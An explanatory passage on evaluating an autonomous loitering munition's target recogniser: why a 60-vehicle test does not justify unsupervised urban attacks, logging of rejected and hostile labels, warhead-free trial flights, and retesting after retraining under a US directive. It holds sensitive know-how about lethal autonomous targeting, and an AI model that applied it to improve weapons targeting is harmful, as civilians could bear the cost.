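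In the city, the vehicle test provides little evidence about most of the untested objects, because many of them aren't vehicles, such as market stalls, water tanks, generators and shelters. A survey would soon be out of date as people moved, rebuilt and improvised. An operator could check each hostile label, but if each check took two minutes, 150 wrong labels would take five hours, and a tired operator might start approving them without looking properly. Even when the recogniser correctly identifies a tank in a crowded street, the commander has to judge whether the expected harm to civilians nearby would be excessive, which no labelling test can measure. The 60-type test does not support letting the weapon attack alone in the city.

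### Monitoring and retesting

The American directive requires a monitoring regime before fielding, to detect changes in the environment, the data or the use of the weapon that could contribute to failures. A log of rejected objects, with the image, place, time and scores for each, would serve this purpose well. If the recogniser normally rejected 4% of vehicles on the desert road but rejected 15% one week after an aid convoy arrived, the commander would know that the traffic had changed. The army could then suspend unsupervised use, identify the new vehicles from the log and have the evaluator test them.

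A log of rejected objects would miss the worst errors, because the system doesn't reject a civilian object that it labels hostile. The system also needs to record every hostile label and a random sample of everything else. A loitering munition has to transmit its images before it attacks, because the attack destroys it and the wreckage of the target may not show what the target was.

A safer option is to fly the recogniser over the area without a warhead and have people check its labels. This would count its errors on the objects actually there, including types that no survey had recorded, but it could take a long time. On the desert road before the survey, if the recogniser labelled 10% of untested objects as hostile, it would make about one such error in every ten searches. The army would need roughly 30 searches without one to be fairly confident that the rate was below 10%, and the result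 would apply only while the traffic stayed similar.

Developers will want to train the recogniser on the logged objects. Retraining can change which objects it rejects, so the evaluator has to repeat the test on the old objects and add new unfamiliar ones. The directive requires appropriate testing of any changes made after the initial operational test. Autonomous weapons that went through senior review need another review if their algorithms, environments or targets "substantially differ" from those already approved.

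Moving from the desert road to the city would surely count as a substantial difference. Moving from March to August on the same farmland, with the same targets, is a less clear case because only the civilian objects have changed. Officials could avoid the argument by specifying the season in the original approval.

The directive also requires developers to show that they can reprogram a weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Retraining a recogniser might take a day, but finding and recording 60 vehicles for the test could take weeks. Until the evaluator finishes, the army can restrict the weapon to fewer places and target types, or require an operator to identify every target.
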